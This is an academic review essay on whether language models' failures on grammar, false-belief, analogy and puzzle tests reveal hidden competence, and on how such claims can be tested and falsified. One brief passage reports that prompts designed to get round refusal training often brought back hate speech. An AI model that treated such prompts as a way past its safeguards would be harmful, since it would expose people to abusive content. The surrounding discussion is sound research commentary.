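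If Katzir and Fox are right, a model's mistake is not comparable to a tired speaker's slip. Some claims of hidden competence may still be testable, because Millière and Rathkopf define competence only by what a system can do under fair conditions, and a system can meet that definition without having a separate grammar and memory. Katzir and Fox are also criticizing language models as theories of the human mind, and a program can be a bad theory of the mind but still be able to do a task that it fails under one prompt. Millière notes that people have also used the distinction between competence and performance against language models, to dismiss them as irrelevant to linguistics.

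Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, explains the failures differently. He accepts that people make mistakes through limited memory or lapses of attention, but thinks that models fail because they have learned superficial shortcuts instead of the structure of the problem. In one study he cites, BERT, an early language model, was almost perfect on logic problems generated in the same way as its training problems. Its accuracy fell when researchers generated problems from the same range by a slightly different method, and it was close to chance on harder problems. Fodor's evidence came from models available by early 2025, and much of it from older ones, so it cannot show how current models fail. But he thinks the evidence has refuted many claims of competence, which means he regards such claims as open to refutation.

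Mitchell is sceptical of many claims about models but accepts the distinction between competence and performance. Her group gave models and people a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models did badly when they received the grids as images, but in some cases a model stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because it had misjudged the size of the grid. Mitchell counts this as competence in abstract reasoning that the model could not use because of a problem with vision.

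Her group also found apparent successes that deserve less credit. When the models received the grids as text and produced the right output, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Mitchell's case for hidden competence is stronger than a bare excuse because it has a second piece of evidence, the stated rule. A stated rule might not be what produced the output, but when her group checked, the rules almost always matched the grids the models had produced, including the incorrect grids.

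Popper's argument suggests that a claim of hidden competence can accommodate any failure, but none of these critics puts the charge in that form. Fodor thinks many of the claims are false, Katzir and Fox reject the comparison with human speakers, and Mitchell accepts some of the claims when there is separate evidence for them. Anyone who uses the orthodox analysis still faces the logical problem.

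### Ruling out luck and copied answers

Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis mainly because it makes abilities too easy to have. They imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any written answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular two-token answer is one in 2.5 billion. If one success were enough for an ability, UNIFORM would be able to answer any question that has a written answer.

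The word "reliably" in the orthodox analysis already deals with UNIFORM. The model has to succeed across a range of problems, and how often it must succeed depends on the ability. Harding and Sharadin say that even one instance of producing hate speech may be a concern. Reliability makes a claim easier to test once the conditions are fixed. If someone says that a model gets at least 90% of two-digit sums right with a particular prompt, and it gets 40 out of 100 right, the claim is almost certainly false. But the definition still begins with "there is some set of conditions", so someone defending the model's ability can move on to another prompt.

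Reliable success can also be a coincidence. If a model is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for 23 + 34, it gives the right answer without adding. A tester could do this for every sum by working out the answer first and putting it in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin count any procedure that turns a problem into text for the model as a prompting strategy, so this one qualifies. The orthodox analysis is therefore too easy to satisfy, as well as too hard to refute, because any model that can copy an answer from its prompt would count as able to add.

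In practice, too, a good score can be weak evidence of the ability a test is meant to measure, because a model may succeed by other means. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using simple rules of thumb, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse when they wrote sentences for which these rules gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset meant to test reasoning about causes.

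Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement about "trying". On their account, a model can do a task if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model tries to add, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding rather than at something else, such as repeating a number from the prompt. They do not mean that the model has intentions.

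They propose a behavioural test with two parts:

- The output should change when the tester makes a change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24 in the sum.
- The output should stay the same when the tester makes a change that does not matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34".

A model following the instruction to output 57 fails the first part, because it still gives 57 when the sum changes. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may happen to give 57, but it fails the second part because it is likely to give another number when the wording changes. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, would have failed too, because his answers depended on who asked the question, which makes no difference to a sum. As Mitchell recounts, Oskar Pfungst found in 1907 that Hans could answer only when he could see the face of a questioner who knew the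 answer.

### Is "it wasn't trying" a new excuse?

Defenders could use the new condition as the excuse critics accuse them of wanting, saying after a failure that the model could have done the task but wasn't trying. Harding and Sharadin partly prevent this by defining trying independently of success. Suppose a model always forgets to carry and gives 52 for 27 + 35. If it gives 52 however the tester words the question, and a different number when the sum changes, it is trying to add and failing, so its mistakes count as evidence against its ability to add.

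Their procedure also tells the tester to choose in advance a test of whether the model is trying. The tester then gives the model many problems under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and measures how often the rest are correct. If no set of conditions leads to reliable success, the tester concludes that the model lacks the ability. This conclusion goes beyond their definition, which requires only that some suitable set of conditions exists, possibly one the tester hasn't tried. The procedure can produce a negative conclusion only because the tester stops searching after several sets.

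More seriously, the test excludes many of the failures that critics care about. A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem often gives different wrong answers when the question is reworded, and under the second part of the test, that counts as not trying. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 sums right however they are worded, and guesses at the other 80, giving a new wrong number each time. The tester excludes the 80 guesses and concludes that the model was right on all 20 sums it tried, but it would be just as reasonable to conclude that the model can do a fifth of the sums.

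In Jiang and Zhai's results for GPT-4.1 with 1,024 names, discarding the 32.7% of problems on which the model got only one version right would raise its accuracy from 73.1% to about 84% (56.8 out of the remaining 67.3). Discarding answers does not always raise accuracy, since a model that guesses yes or no at random would still score about 50% on the remaining problems. The effect is greatest when there are many possible wrong answers and a guess is unlikely to be repeated.

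Harding and Sharadin recognize this danger. They say that results are more trustworthy when a model tries on more of the problems, and that testers should hesitate to credit it with an ability if it tries on only a narrow range. They do not say how narrow is too narrow. Testers can at least report the share of outputs they discarded, so that readers can distinguish a model that succeeds in all 100 attempts from one that succeeds in 20 and produces nothing usable in the other 80.

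The test hardly works for some tasks. In translation, almost any change to a sentence affects how it should be translated, so a tester may have no irrelevant change to make. Harding and Sharadin admit this, and they also accept that behaviour alone may not reveal what an output is directed at. Without a working test, anyone can excuse a failure by saying the model wasn't trying, just as they can by saying the prompt was confusing.

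Harding and Sharadin also imagine a model whose training has worked so well that it never attempts hate speech, even when prompts are designed to elicit it. They think it would be natural to say that the training has removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and their definition would then credit it with the ability. One amendment they consider would count only actions that are practically available to the model, meaning those it has some real probability of producing. This would make the claim testable, because testers can estimate that probability.

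Hidden competence is sometimes a good explanation for failure. Models trained on human feedback usually refuse to write hate speech, and a tester might conclude that they can't. Harding and Sharadin think that such training mostly changes what the models try to do. If so, a different prompt should bring the behaviour back, and prompts designed to get round the training often did. By Lakatos's standard this is a progressive repair, because it led to a success that the first test gave no reason to expect. An explanation that appeals to trying but leads to no such prompt deserves much less credit.

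### When denial is unfalsifiable

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro (2026), a neurobiologist who studies insects, accuses sceptics of unfalsifiability. He thinks people often treat evidence of intelligence differently depending on what produced it. They accept that a system has done something impressive but discount it as imitation. His mimicry trap combines a prior belief that a system cannot have some ability, behaviour that would be evidence of the ability in another system, and a reinterpretation of the behaviour that preserves the belief. Each of these can be reasonable on its own, but the belief becomes unfalsifiable when the reinterpretation would work on any behaviour.

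One of Gilestro's examples is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence. As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires processing meanings, language models process only the form of text, and so they are not intelligent. A model's behavior could count against this conclusion only if it could show that models process more than form, and Gilestro finds no account in Floridi's work of what would show that. He also says that Floridi early on cited models' failures at simple mathematics and at the Turing test, but kept his conclusion when models improved. Floridi could reply that he is explaining what intelligence means, not predicting what models will do. That is a legitimate aim for a philosopher, but it would mean that models' failures at mathematics were never evidence for his view either.

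Wang and Ma find both testable and untestable claims in Chomsky's criticism of language models. One claim is that the models cannot tell possible human languages from impossible ones. Wang and Ma trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions of it, including one with every sentence reversed. The models learned the reversed version less well, with prediction errors up to 2.25 times as large as for ordinary English. The experiment was small, and the researchers ran each condition only once, but the results are relevant to the claim. Chomsky's other claim, as they describe it, is that models can never have true intelligence however much they learn, and no experiment of this kind could count against it.

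Popper's argument helps to explain what has gone wrong in such cases. Taken literally, the sceptic's claim that a model cannot do a task under any conditions is very easy to falsify, because one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds is enough. The sceptic makes it unfalsifiable only by refusing to count that success. The defender's claim that the model can do the task under some conditions is hard to falsify from the start, so the defender has to make it testable by saying in advance which conditions matter.

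Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that models keep improving, and to say at what point they would admit that the behaviour is no longer mimicry. He requires their criterion to be operational, meaning that someone could run the test and measure the outcome. It must also be consistent, so that a person or animal who met it would get credit too. Finally, the sceptic must specify it in advance and accept the result. He thinks a sceptic who meets all three conditions is doing science. Defenders of hidden competence ought to meet them as well, because they are tempted to explain away failures just as sceptics are tempted to explain away successes.

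Nobody has said how to measure "genuine understanding", so it is not an operational criterion. Fodor asks for reasoning that is unaffected by irrelevant changes to a problem's format, names or numbers, which is a better criterion because testers can make those changes and count the errors. "It would succeed under fair conditions" is just as vague as "genuine understanding" until the defender describes the conditions, for example by claiming that the model will get 90% of the same problems right with a higher output limit.

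Consistency is harder to apply. Sceptics should not demand perfection of a model if people who plainly have the ability also make mistakes. But under Gilestro's wording, they might have to accept a test that is good evidence about people and poor evidence about models. Fodor doubts that a model needs the same insight as a person to solve hard maths problems with numerical answers, and Mitchell points out that models can memorise far more than people can. Sceptics can answer Gilestro by applying one rule to everyone, that recalled answers don't show reasoning, and checking for recall more carefully where it is more likely. Defenders must extend any excuse they make for one system to every system in the same position. If a prompt is too confusing for one model's failure on it to count, nobody should use it to show that a rival model lacks the ability.

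The requirement to specify a criterion in advance limits excuses most directly. Gilestro describes how scientists responded to crows that made and used tools by calling the behaviour instinct, then a conditioned reflex, then a specialised adaptation, changing the standard each time. A defender of hidden competence also changes the standard by blaming a model's failures on the wording of a question, then the output limit, then interference. If the defender names all three before the test and the tester removes them, another failure counts against the claim. Philosophers of science would also want a severe test, one that a model without the ability would probably fail.

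Even two people who meet all three constraints can disagree about how to interpret a result. Suppose a defender says beforehand that a model can solve ordering problems if it gets at least 90% of them right in some version, and a sceptic says that it can't unless it gets at least 90% right in every equivalent version. GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% and 65.0% on the two versions of Jiang and Zhai's 2,048-name problems. These scores would support both the defender's claim that it can solve them and the sceptic's claim that it can't, even though either claim could have failed the test. They would agree about what the model did but disagree about how consistently it must succeed across versions to count as having the ability.

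## Grammar and false-belief tests: is the form of the question to blame?

When a model fails a test, a tester can change only the test's form to check whether the form caused the failure. Researchers have done this in disputes about nested clauses, judgments of grammar, and stories about characters with false beliefs. Scores changed in all three, but they did not always improve.

### Nested clauses

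English verbs agree with their subjects even when other nouns come between them. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys", so one subject-verb pair is nested inside another. Many linguists regard the ability to process such nesting as a hallmark of human language. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested this ability in four sizes of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. At each verb, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct and incorrect forms, without asking it a question. A model that guessed would be right half the time.

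The largest model made almost no mistakes on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red". Accuracy fell when the researchers put three more words, such as "near the cabinet", between "man" and "holds". All four models did worst when the inner subject was the only singular noun, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". In such sentences they gave the wrong form, "hold", the higher probability more than half the time. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, "are", although it is further from its subject, so distance alone cannot explain the errors. In an earlier study, people who took a similar test in Italian also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance. The difference in language makes the comparison less direct.

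In 2024 Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences with no preparation. To make the comparison fairer, he put a few worked examples in the prompt. According to Millière and Rathkopf, language models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced. The examples might have made no difference, and that result would have counted against Lampinen's explanation.

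The examples may have oriented the models or taught them. Ordinary text rarely nests clauses more than two deep, so a few examples could signal that unusual sentences are coming. But they could also supply a rule the models lacked, such as matching the next verb to the noun after "that". A tester could check by changing the examples. If sentences with a different structure help just as much, the examples are probably orienting the model. If only sentences with the same pattern help, the model may be copying the pattern. Success on sentences nested more deeply than the examples is some evidence against copying.

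Practice may have taught the people too, since Millière thinks that humans may need some experience with the task before they do well on the hardest sentences. If so, the original comparison was between people with practice and models without it, and it does not show that models are worse under equal conditions. Even a comparison under equal conditions would not show whether a model had the ability before it saw the examples. To show that GPT-2 in particular had a hidden competence, someone would have to give it the examples and find that it improved.

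### Judging a sentence and preferring it

The dispute over grammaticality judgments began with a more direct test. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, davinci-002 and davinci-003, whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Eighty people judged the same sentences. The models tended to answer "yes" whether or not a sentence was grammatical, and they often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question. People were more accurate and more consistent than the models. The two GPT-3 models were right 59% and 56% of the time.

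In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that this question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

A minimal pair shows how the two methods can disagree. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the example of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Both sentences begin with "Every child", so that part contributes equally to their probabilities. Suppose a model then gives "has" a probability of 4% and "have" 0.2% (invented numbers), and "studied" is equally likely after either. The correct sentence is 20 times as probable as the other, so the model passes.

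Now suppose a tester shows the same model one sentence at a time and asks, "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" The model might give "Yes" a probability of 90% after the correct sentence and 70% after the incorrect one. "Yes" is the more likely answer both times, so the model is right once and wrong once, no better than guessing. The probability of "Yes" did depend on the verb, but the model's general tendency to say "yes" hid the difference.

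Hu and Levy tested six models, three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and three from Google's Flan-T5 family, and compared string probabilities with answers to three kinds of prompt. The probabilities gave better scores on 735 minimal pairs of English sentences and, with a few exceptions, on tests of predicting a word or choosing the more plausible one. Models that scored above chance on the grammar questions did better when the question showed both sentences at once. The answers also agreed less with the probabilities as the prompts and tasks moved further from next-word prediction. We would expect this if answering questions about language adds a difficulty of its own, though worked examples, which Hu and Levy did not give the models, might have narrowed the gap.

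Hu and colleagues applied the same method to the 80 disputed sentences. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, then checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. Scores were at or near 100% for every construction except nested clauses, on which people had scored only 47.1%. Within the set, more people also accepted a sentence when its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) was lower relative to its partner's, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci-002 and −0.67 for davinci-003.

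Some of the human "errors" were doubtful too. The original study counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. It also rejected singular "themselves", which many English speakers use. Hu and colleagues think that speakers differ in what they accept, and calling these answers lapses of attention would be making excuses for people.

Hu and colleagues' most informative test kept the question but removed a second obstacle, the answer format. In the original study, people pressed one of two keys, while models could answer in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave models the exact human instructions, to respond with C for correct or N for not correct, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci-002. But davinci-002 and davinci-003 still performed near chance. The answer format therefore explained why davinci-003 kept answering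 "yes", but not why its judgments were so poor. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, by contrast, scored higher than the human participants under the original study's marking.

### Is a higher probability enough?

The original researchers responded in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) that applying different standards to people and models overestimates what AI can do. People had judged each sentence on its own, while the new method only required a model to rank two sentences. The researchers therefore looked for a cut-off in the models' probabilities that would separate good sentences from bad ones. Even the best possible cut-off sorted only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, about the same as when the models answered questions. For 13 other models, whose probabilities Hu and Frank had collected, the best cut-offs sorted between 55% and 61% of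 sentences correctly.

A single cut-off is a very hard test because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. A long, correct sentence about accordions can easily be less probable than a short, incorrect one about dogs. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of these differences. The poor results show that probability alone is a bad measure of grammaticality across different sentences, but they don't show that the models had failed to learn the grammar.

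Still, the critics are right that preferring one of two sentences is a weaker achievement than judging a sentence on its own. Someone who can tell which of two parcels is heavier may not know whether either weighs more than two kilograms. The people in the study could judge single sentences, which the davinci models could not do reliably.

The critics also suggest that a model may assign higher probability to grammatical sentences because similar wording is more common in its training text. "Child has" is presumably more common than "child have", so a model could rate the right sentence as more probable without having learned agreement. This worry is reasonable for easy pairs. A better test uses sentences in which the nearby words favour the wrong verb, as the nested clauses did. GPT-2 failed some of those tests, so comparing probabilities doesn't guarantee a pass.

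Hu and Levy propose that a language model's competence is the information in the probabilities it assigns to isolated sentences, and its performance is how it responds to prompts. They were partly answering Roni Katzir, who argued that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because extra time or resources do not help it recover from an error. Hu and Levy reply that giving a model worked examples, or letting it reason in writing before it answers, can correct many errors.

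Their proposal makes at least some claims of hidden competence easy to test. A model that answers questions badly may still have the competence, unless it also gives the wrong sentences higher probabilities. By this standard, GPT-2 lacked part of the competence for nested clauses. Because the proposal concerns sentences in isolation, that would be true even if examples had later raised GPT-2's score. Lampinen's defenders would probably find this standard too strict.

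The proposal also excludes judging sentences from grammatical competence by definition. Dentella, Günther and Leivada say they never claimed that the models had no grammar, only that the models were worse than people at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The evidence on the davinci models is compatible with both positions, since these models usually ranked the sentences in a pair correctly but judged single sentences badly.

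### Whether smaller models suffer more

If the form of the question is an obstacle, weaker models should have more trouble with it, just as younger children have more trouble with confusing instructions. If small models lack the ability, they should do about equally badly on any test of it. Hu and Frank made this prediction and tested it on 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On each of four tasks, they measured the gap between the models' scores with an easier and a harder testing method.

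The gap tended to shrink as models grew, but the statistical evidence was strong only for predicting words (p = 0.005) and for analogies (p = 0.009). Here *p* is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if size made no difference to the gap. The grammar result barely met the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.046), and would miss a stricter threshold of 0.0125, which allows for running four tests. Trick problems like the one about the chair and the coat showed no significant pattern.

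Two model families, Pythia and OLMo, showed almost no change in the grammar gap. At every size, their answers to the question were little better than guessing. Hu and Frank suggest that the gap might start to shrink in larger models from these families. They offered this explanation only after seeing the results, but anyone with a larger Pythia or OLMo model can test it.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through ten stages of its training. On analogies and word prediction, the less demanding method gave better results earlier in training. They left grammar out because even the fully trained model did poorly when asked directly. So the grammar results could have contradicted the prediction but supported it, though only narrowly.

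### What newer models do with grammar

The davinci models are now several generations old. GPT-4 was already better than people at the original task, so a defender no longer needs to excuse its performance. The critics pointed out that the sentences had been online before Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4, so they may have been in its training data. That is a fair concern about any public test, but it can't explain successes with new sentences.

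In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) describes an informal experiment with GPT-5. He asked people and the model to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Participants then rated the sentences without knowing who had written them. They rated the model's sentences about as meaningless as the people's, and guessed the author about equally well for both. Writing such sentences requires some control over grammar apart from meaning, but it is a different task from judging whether a given sentence is grammatical.

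Lupyan also reports preliminary tests of base models, though he gives no scores. The models' probabilities distinguish good sentences from bad, but the models seem unable to give an explicit verdict, and they struggle to write an ungrammatical sentence on purpose. They could separate grammar from meaning after a small amount of fine-tuning on general instructions, which included no examples of grammaticality judgments. If this holds up, it supports the view that base models already have the grammar but lack the skill of answering questions about it.

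He goes further and says that competence in a language consists in using it. His five-year-old speaks very well but cannot say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. So he thinks it absurd to conclude that ChatGPT lacks the principles of language because it failed to diagram a sentence the way one school of linguistics prescribes. His argument seems right about diagrams, which most adults can't draw either, but it is less persuasive about simple judgments of grammaticality, which most adults can make.

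### False beliefs

The wording of a false-belief test can help a model pass as well as cause it to fail. In one story, Ed puts his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study when he isn't looking. The story ends "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and the right continuation is "hall". In a matching true-belief story, Ed watches Seana move them, so the right continuation is "study". Each story also has a version that ends "Ed goes to get the keys from the", which doesn't mention his thoughts.

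Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave 192 such items to 17 models with public weights. They varied 12 basic stories to balance what the character saw, how the story ended and the order in which it mentioned the two places. A model passed if it gave the right place a higher probability than the wrong one, so it never had to interpret a question. In an earlier study by Sean Trott and colleagues, people answered 83% of the false-belief items correctly.

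The researchers looked more closely at OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and many intermediate versions. They found no sign of the test stories in that data. The version with 7 billion parameters scored over 80% on a broad test of grammatical minimal pairs within its first 25 billion tokens of training. It took at least 300 billion tokens for its score on the belief stories to settle above chance. (Elsewhere the paper gives these points as 0.05% and 12.5% of training, which do not fit the token counts, so the order is more reliable than the exact interval.)

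Both tests compare probabilities, so the difficulty of answering a question can't explain the delay. Trouble parsing the sentences is also an unlikely cause of the model's failure, since they are short and plain. The model may have had trouble keeping track of a whole story, but that is hard to separate from following what a character believes.

With more training, the grammar scores stayed high, but the scores on the belief stories fluctuated, and those on false beliefs got worse. The results from the end of the main training stage, before any fine-tuning, show how much the scores depended on the ending. A model that guessed would score 50%.

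| OLMo 2 size (parameters) | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model got about 84% of true-belief stories right but only 30% of false-belief ones, averaged over the two endings. Its overall score was above chance because it usually gave the object's real location, which is correct whenever the character has seen the move.

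The 13-billion-parameter model scores 93.8% on false-belief stories that end with "thinks", which looks impressive on its own, but it scores only 18.8% on true-belief stories with the same ending, for an average of about 56%. These scores are not far from the 100% and zero that a model would get by naming the place where the object is not whenever the word "thinks" appears. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore argue that a model deserves credit for understanding beliefs only if it succeeds whether the belief is true or false.

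They suggest an explanation from ordinary usage. People often say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure whether Bo went, or know that he didn't. If they knew he had gone, they would be more likely to say "Alex knows". A model trained on such text might learn to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs. Trott and colleagues found that such verbs affect people's answers similarly, though the difference between true and false beliefs is much larger in models.

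The researchers tested this explanation by changing the internal states of a fine-tuned, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. They recorded how these states differed between stories ending in "thinks" and stories ending in "goes", then added or subtracted the difference while the model processed a story they hadn't used to calculate it. The model's answers improved when they added the difference to false-belief stories with "goes" and when they subtracted it from true-belief stories with "thinks". But adding it to false-belief stories that already had "thinks" made the answers worse. The researchers attribute this to redundancy but did not test that explanation.

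They say that the word interferes with genuine social reasoning, sometimes helpfully and sometimes not, and that failures here need not mean that such reasoning is absent. This claim of hidden competence has a problem. Subtracting the effect of "thinks" helped with true beliefs but hurt with false ones. If the word's influence counts as an obstacle when the model fails, the successes it produces cannot fairly count as evidence of competence. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system as the success, and here at least some of it apparently does.

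Larger models outside this sample may do better. Earlier studies found that some proprietary models did as well as adults on false-belief tests, although other researchers made models fail by slightly changing the stories. Among the 17 open models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, instruction tuning raised overall scores and helped somewhat with false-belief stories that ended in "goes". Models with extra reasoning training also scored better overall than base models, but the ending affected them more, and they had particular trouble with false beliefs when the story did not say "thinks".

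The reasoning models' results call for some caution because the test compares the probabilities of ready-made endings. This method lets testers assess a base model without asking it a question, but it also leaves no room for the chain of thought that a reasoning model learned to write first. A tester could give these models the same 192 stories, let them reason before they answer, and see whether the difference between "thinks" and "goes" remains.

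## Reasoning puzzles: counting, output length and task size as explanations of failure

A model may fail a puzzle because the task happens to require another skill, such as counting, or because the answer is too long. A tester can check these explanations by supplying the skill or shortening the answer, then seeing whether the model succeeds. Researchers have tried this with letter-string analogies and with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

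### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, most people change *i j k l* to *i j k m*, moving the last letter one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave problems like this to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem without seeing any worked examples, and the researchers concluded that it appeared able to reason by analogy.

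Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar material in its training text. In *Response* (2023), they described the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet. One begins *x y l k w b f z t n* and ends *p d i c s e*. If *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, then *p d i c* should become *p d i s*, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the shuffled alphabet. Some problems used steps of two, so that *k w b f* became *k w b t*, skipping *z*. Knowing the usual order of the letters doesn't help with these problems, though the rules are no more abstract than before.

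Lewis and Mitchell (2024) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 did much worse than people on these problems. They ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. In some problems they moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, and in others they replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet was unfamiliar. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. Harder problems, such as those with the second string in reverse order, were less informative because people did badly on them too.

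Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that language models fail at problems in shuffled alphabets because they count badly. The argument appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, later published in *PNAS Nexus* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025). They said that a model has to convert each letter into its position in the list to solve these problems, and that language models are known to be poor at counting. If counting is the obstacle, a model with a reliable way to count should do about as well as people.

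In the preprint, they tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. They didn't tell it what to use the code for, but it usually wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions. In the example above, *b f z t* becomes 6 7 8 9 and *b f z n* becomes 6 7 8 10. With the tool, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two. Its overall accuracy was significantly worse than that of people who took the same test when it lacked the tool, but not significantly different when it had it. It did about as well with a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers made up, so it probably hadn't memorised Hodel and West's published problems.

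Some of GPT-4's remaining mistakes support the counting explanation. It got nine out of ten problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it assumed the step was one instead of using the tool to measure it. In the tenth, it used the tool and got the answer right.

But 34 of GPT-4's 50 mistakes were on problems that required it to sort a sequence or replace a letter that was out of place. In 22 of these, it had followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters. People make mistakes like this too. These mistakes are hardly evidence that GPT-4 can't find analogies, but they aren't failures of counting either.

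### How much of the analogy did the tool do?

The two runs also differed in their prompts. Without the tool, GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, but with the tool it was free to reason in writing, and usually did. Its better score might therefore come partly from the written reasoning. Webb and colleagues could have separated the two effects by letting GPT-4 reason in writing without the tool. If it had improved just as much, it would not have needed the tool to count.

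Lewis and Mitchell object that the problems don't require numbering the letters. A solver can see that *n* follows *t* without knowing that *t* is ninth. They had also checked whether the models could find neighbouring letters in the unfamiliar alphabets. GPT-4 named the next letter or symbol correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time, but it still did poorly on the analogies.

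They also think that the tool changes the task by removing the difficulty they wanted to test. The shuffled alphabet was supposed to show whether a model could apply ideas such as "next" and "previous" in an order it had not seen before. The tool turns that unfamiliar sequence of letters into consecutive numbers, whose order is very familiar.

Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. They point out that people also have to keep track of how many times to move to the next letter, which is trivial with the alphabet in view but may not be for a model. This defence is reasonable for steps of two but weaker for steps of one, since GPT-4 could nearly always name the neighbouring letter when asked. Noticing the same relation between two strings may be harder, but that is a large part of solving the analogy.

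Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that letter counting can't explain. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had tested GPT-3 on grids of digits with one entry missing, always in the bottom right corner. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later confirmed the main results for these grids with Mixtral-8x7B, a model with public weights. On the original grids, Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people scored 71.5%. When they moved the gap to a random position, GPT-4 scored only 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's or people's scores.

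GPT-4 could say where the gap was in a simple grid, so it had not simply misread the format. A defender of hidden competence could suggest that the model can continue the text, as it was trained to do, when the gap is at the end but not when it is in the middle. That would be a different obstacle from counting and would need a separate test, perhaps one that lets the model copy out the grid in another order before it answers.

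Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and left out models trained to reason at length, so their results show how GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did when they had to answer at once, not what later models can do. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) still describes the evidence as conflicting on whether language models can apply analogies in new domains.

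### Puzzles that grow

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The same method works for any number of discs.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. In one, red and blue checkers must swap places along a line. In another, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. The last involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers, who worked at Apple, chose puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules, and because they wanted to avoid public maths tests that the models might have seen in training.

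"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model usually had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move. A solution could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made the attempt fail.

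On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds solved almost nothing. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. A model wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

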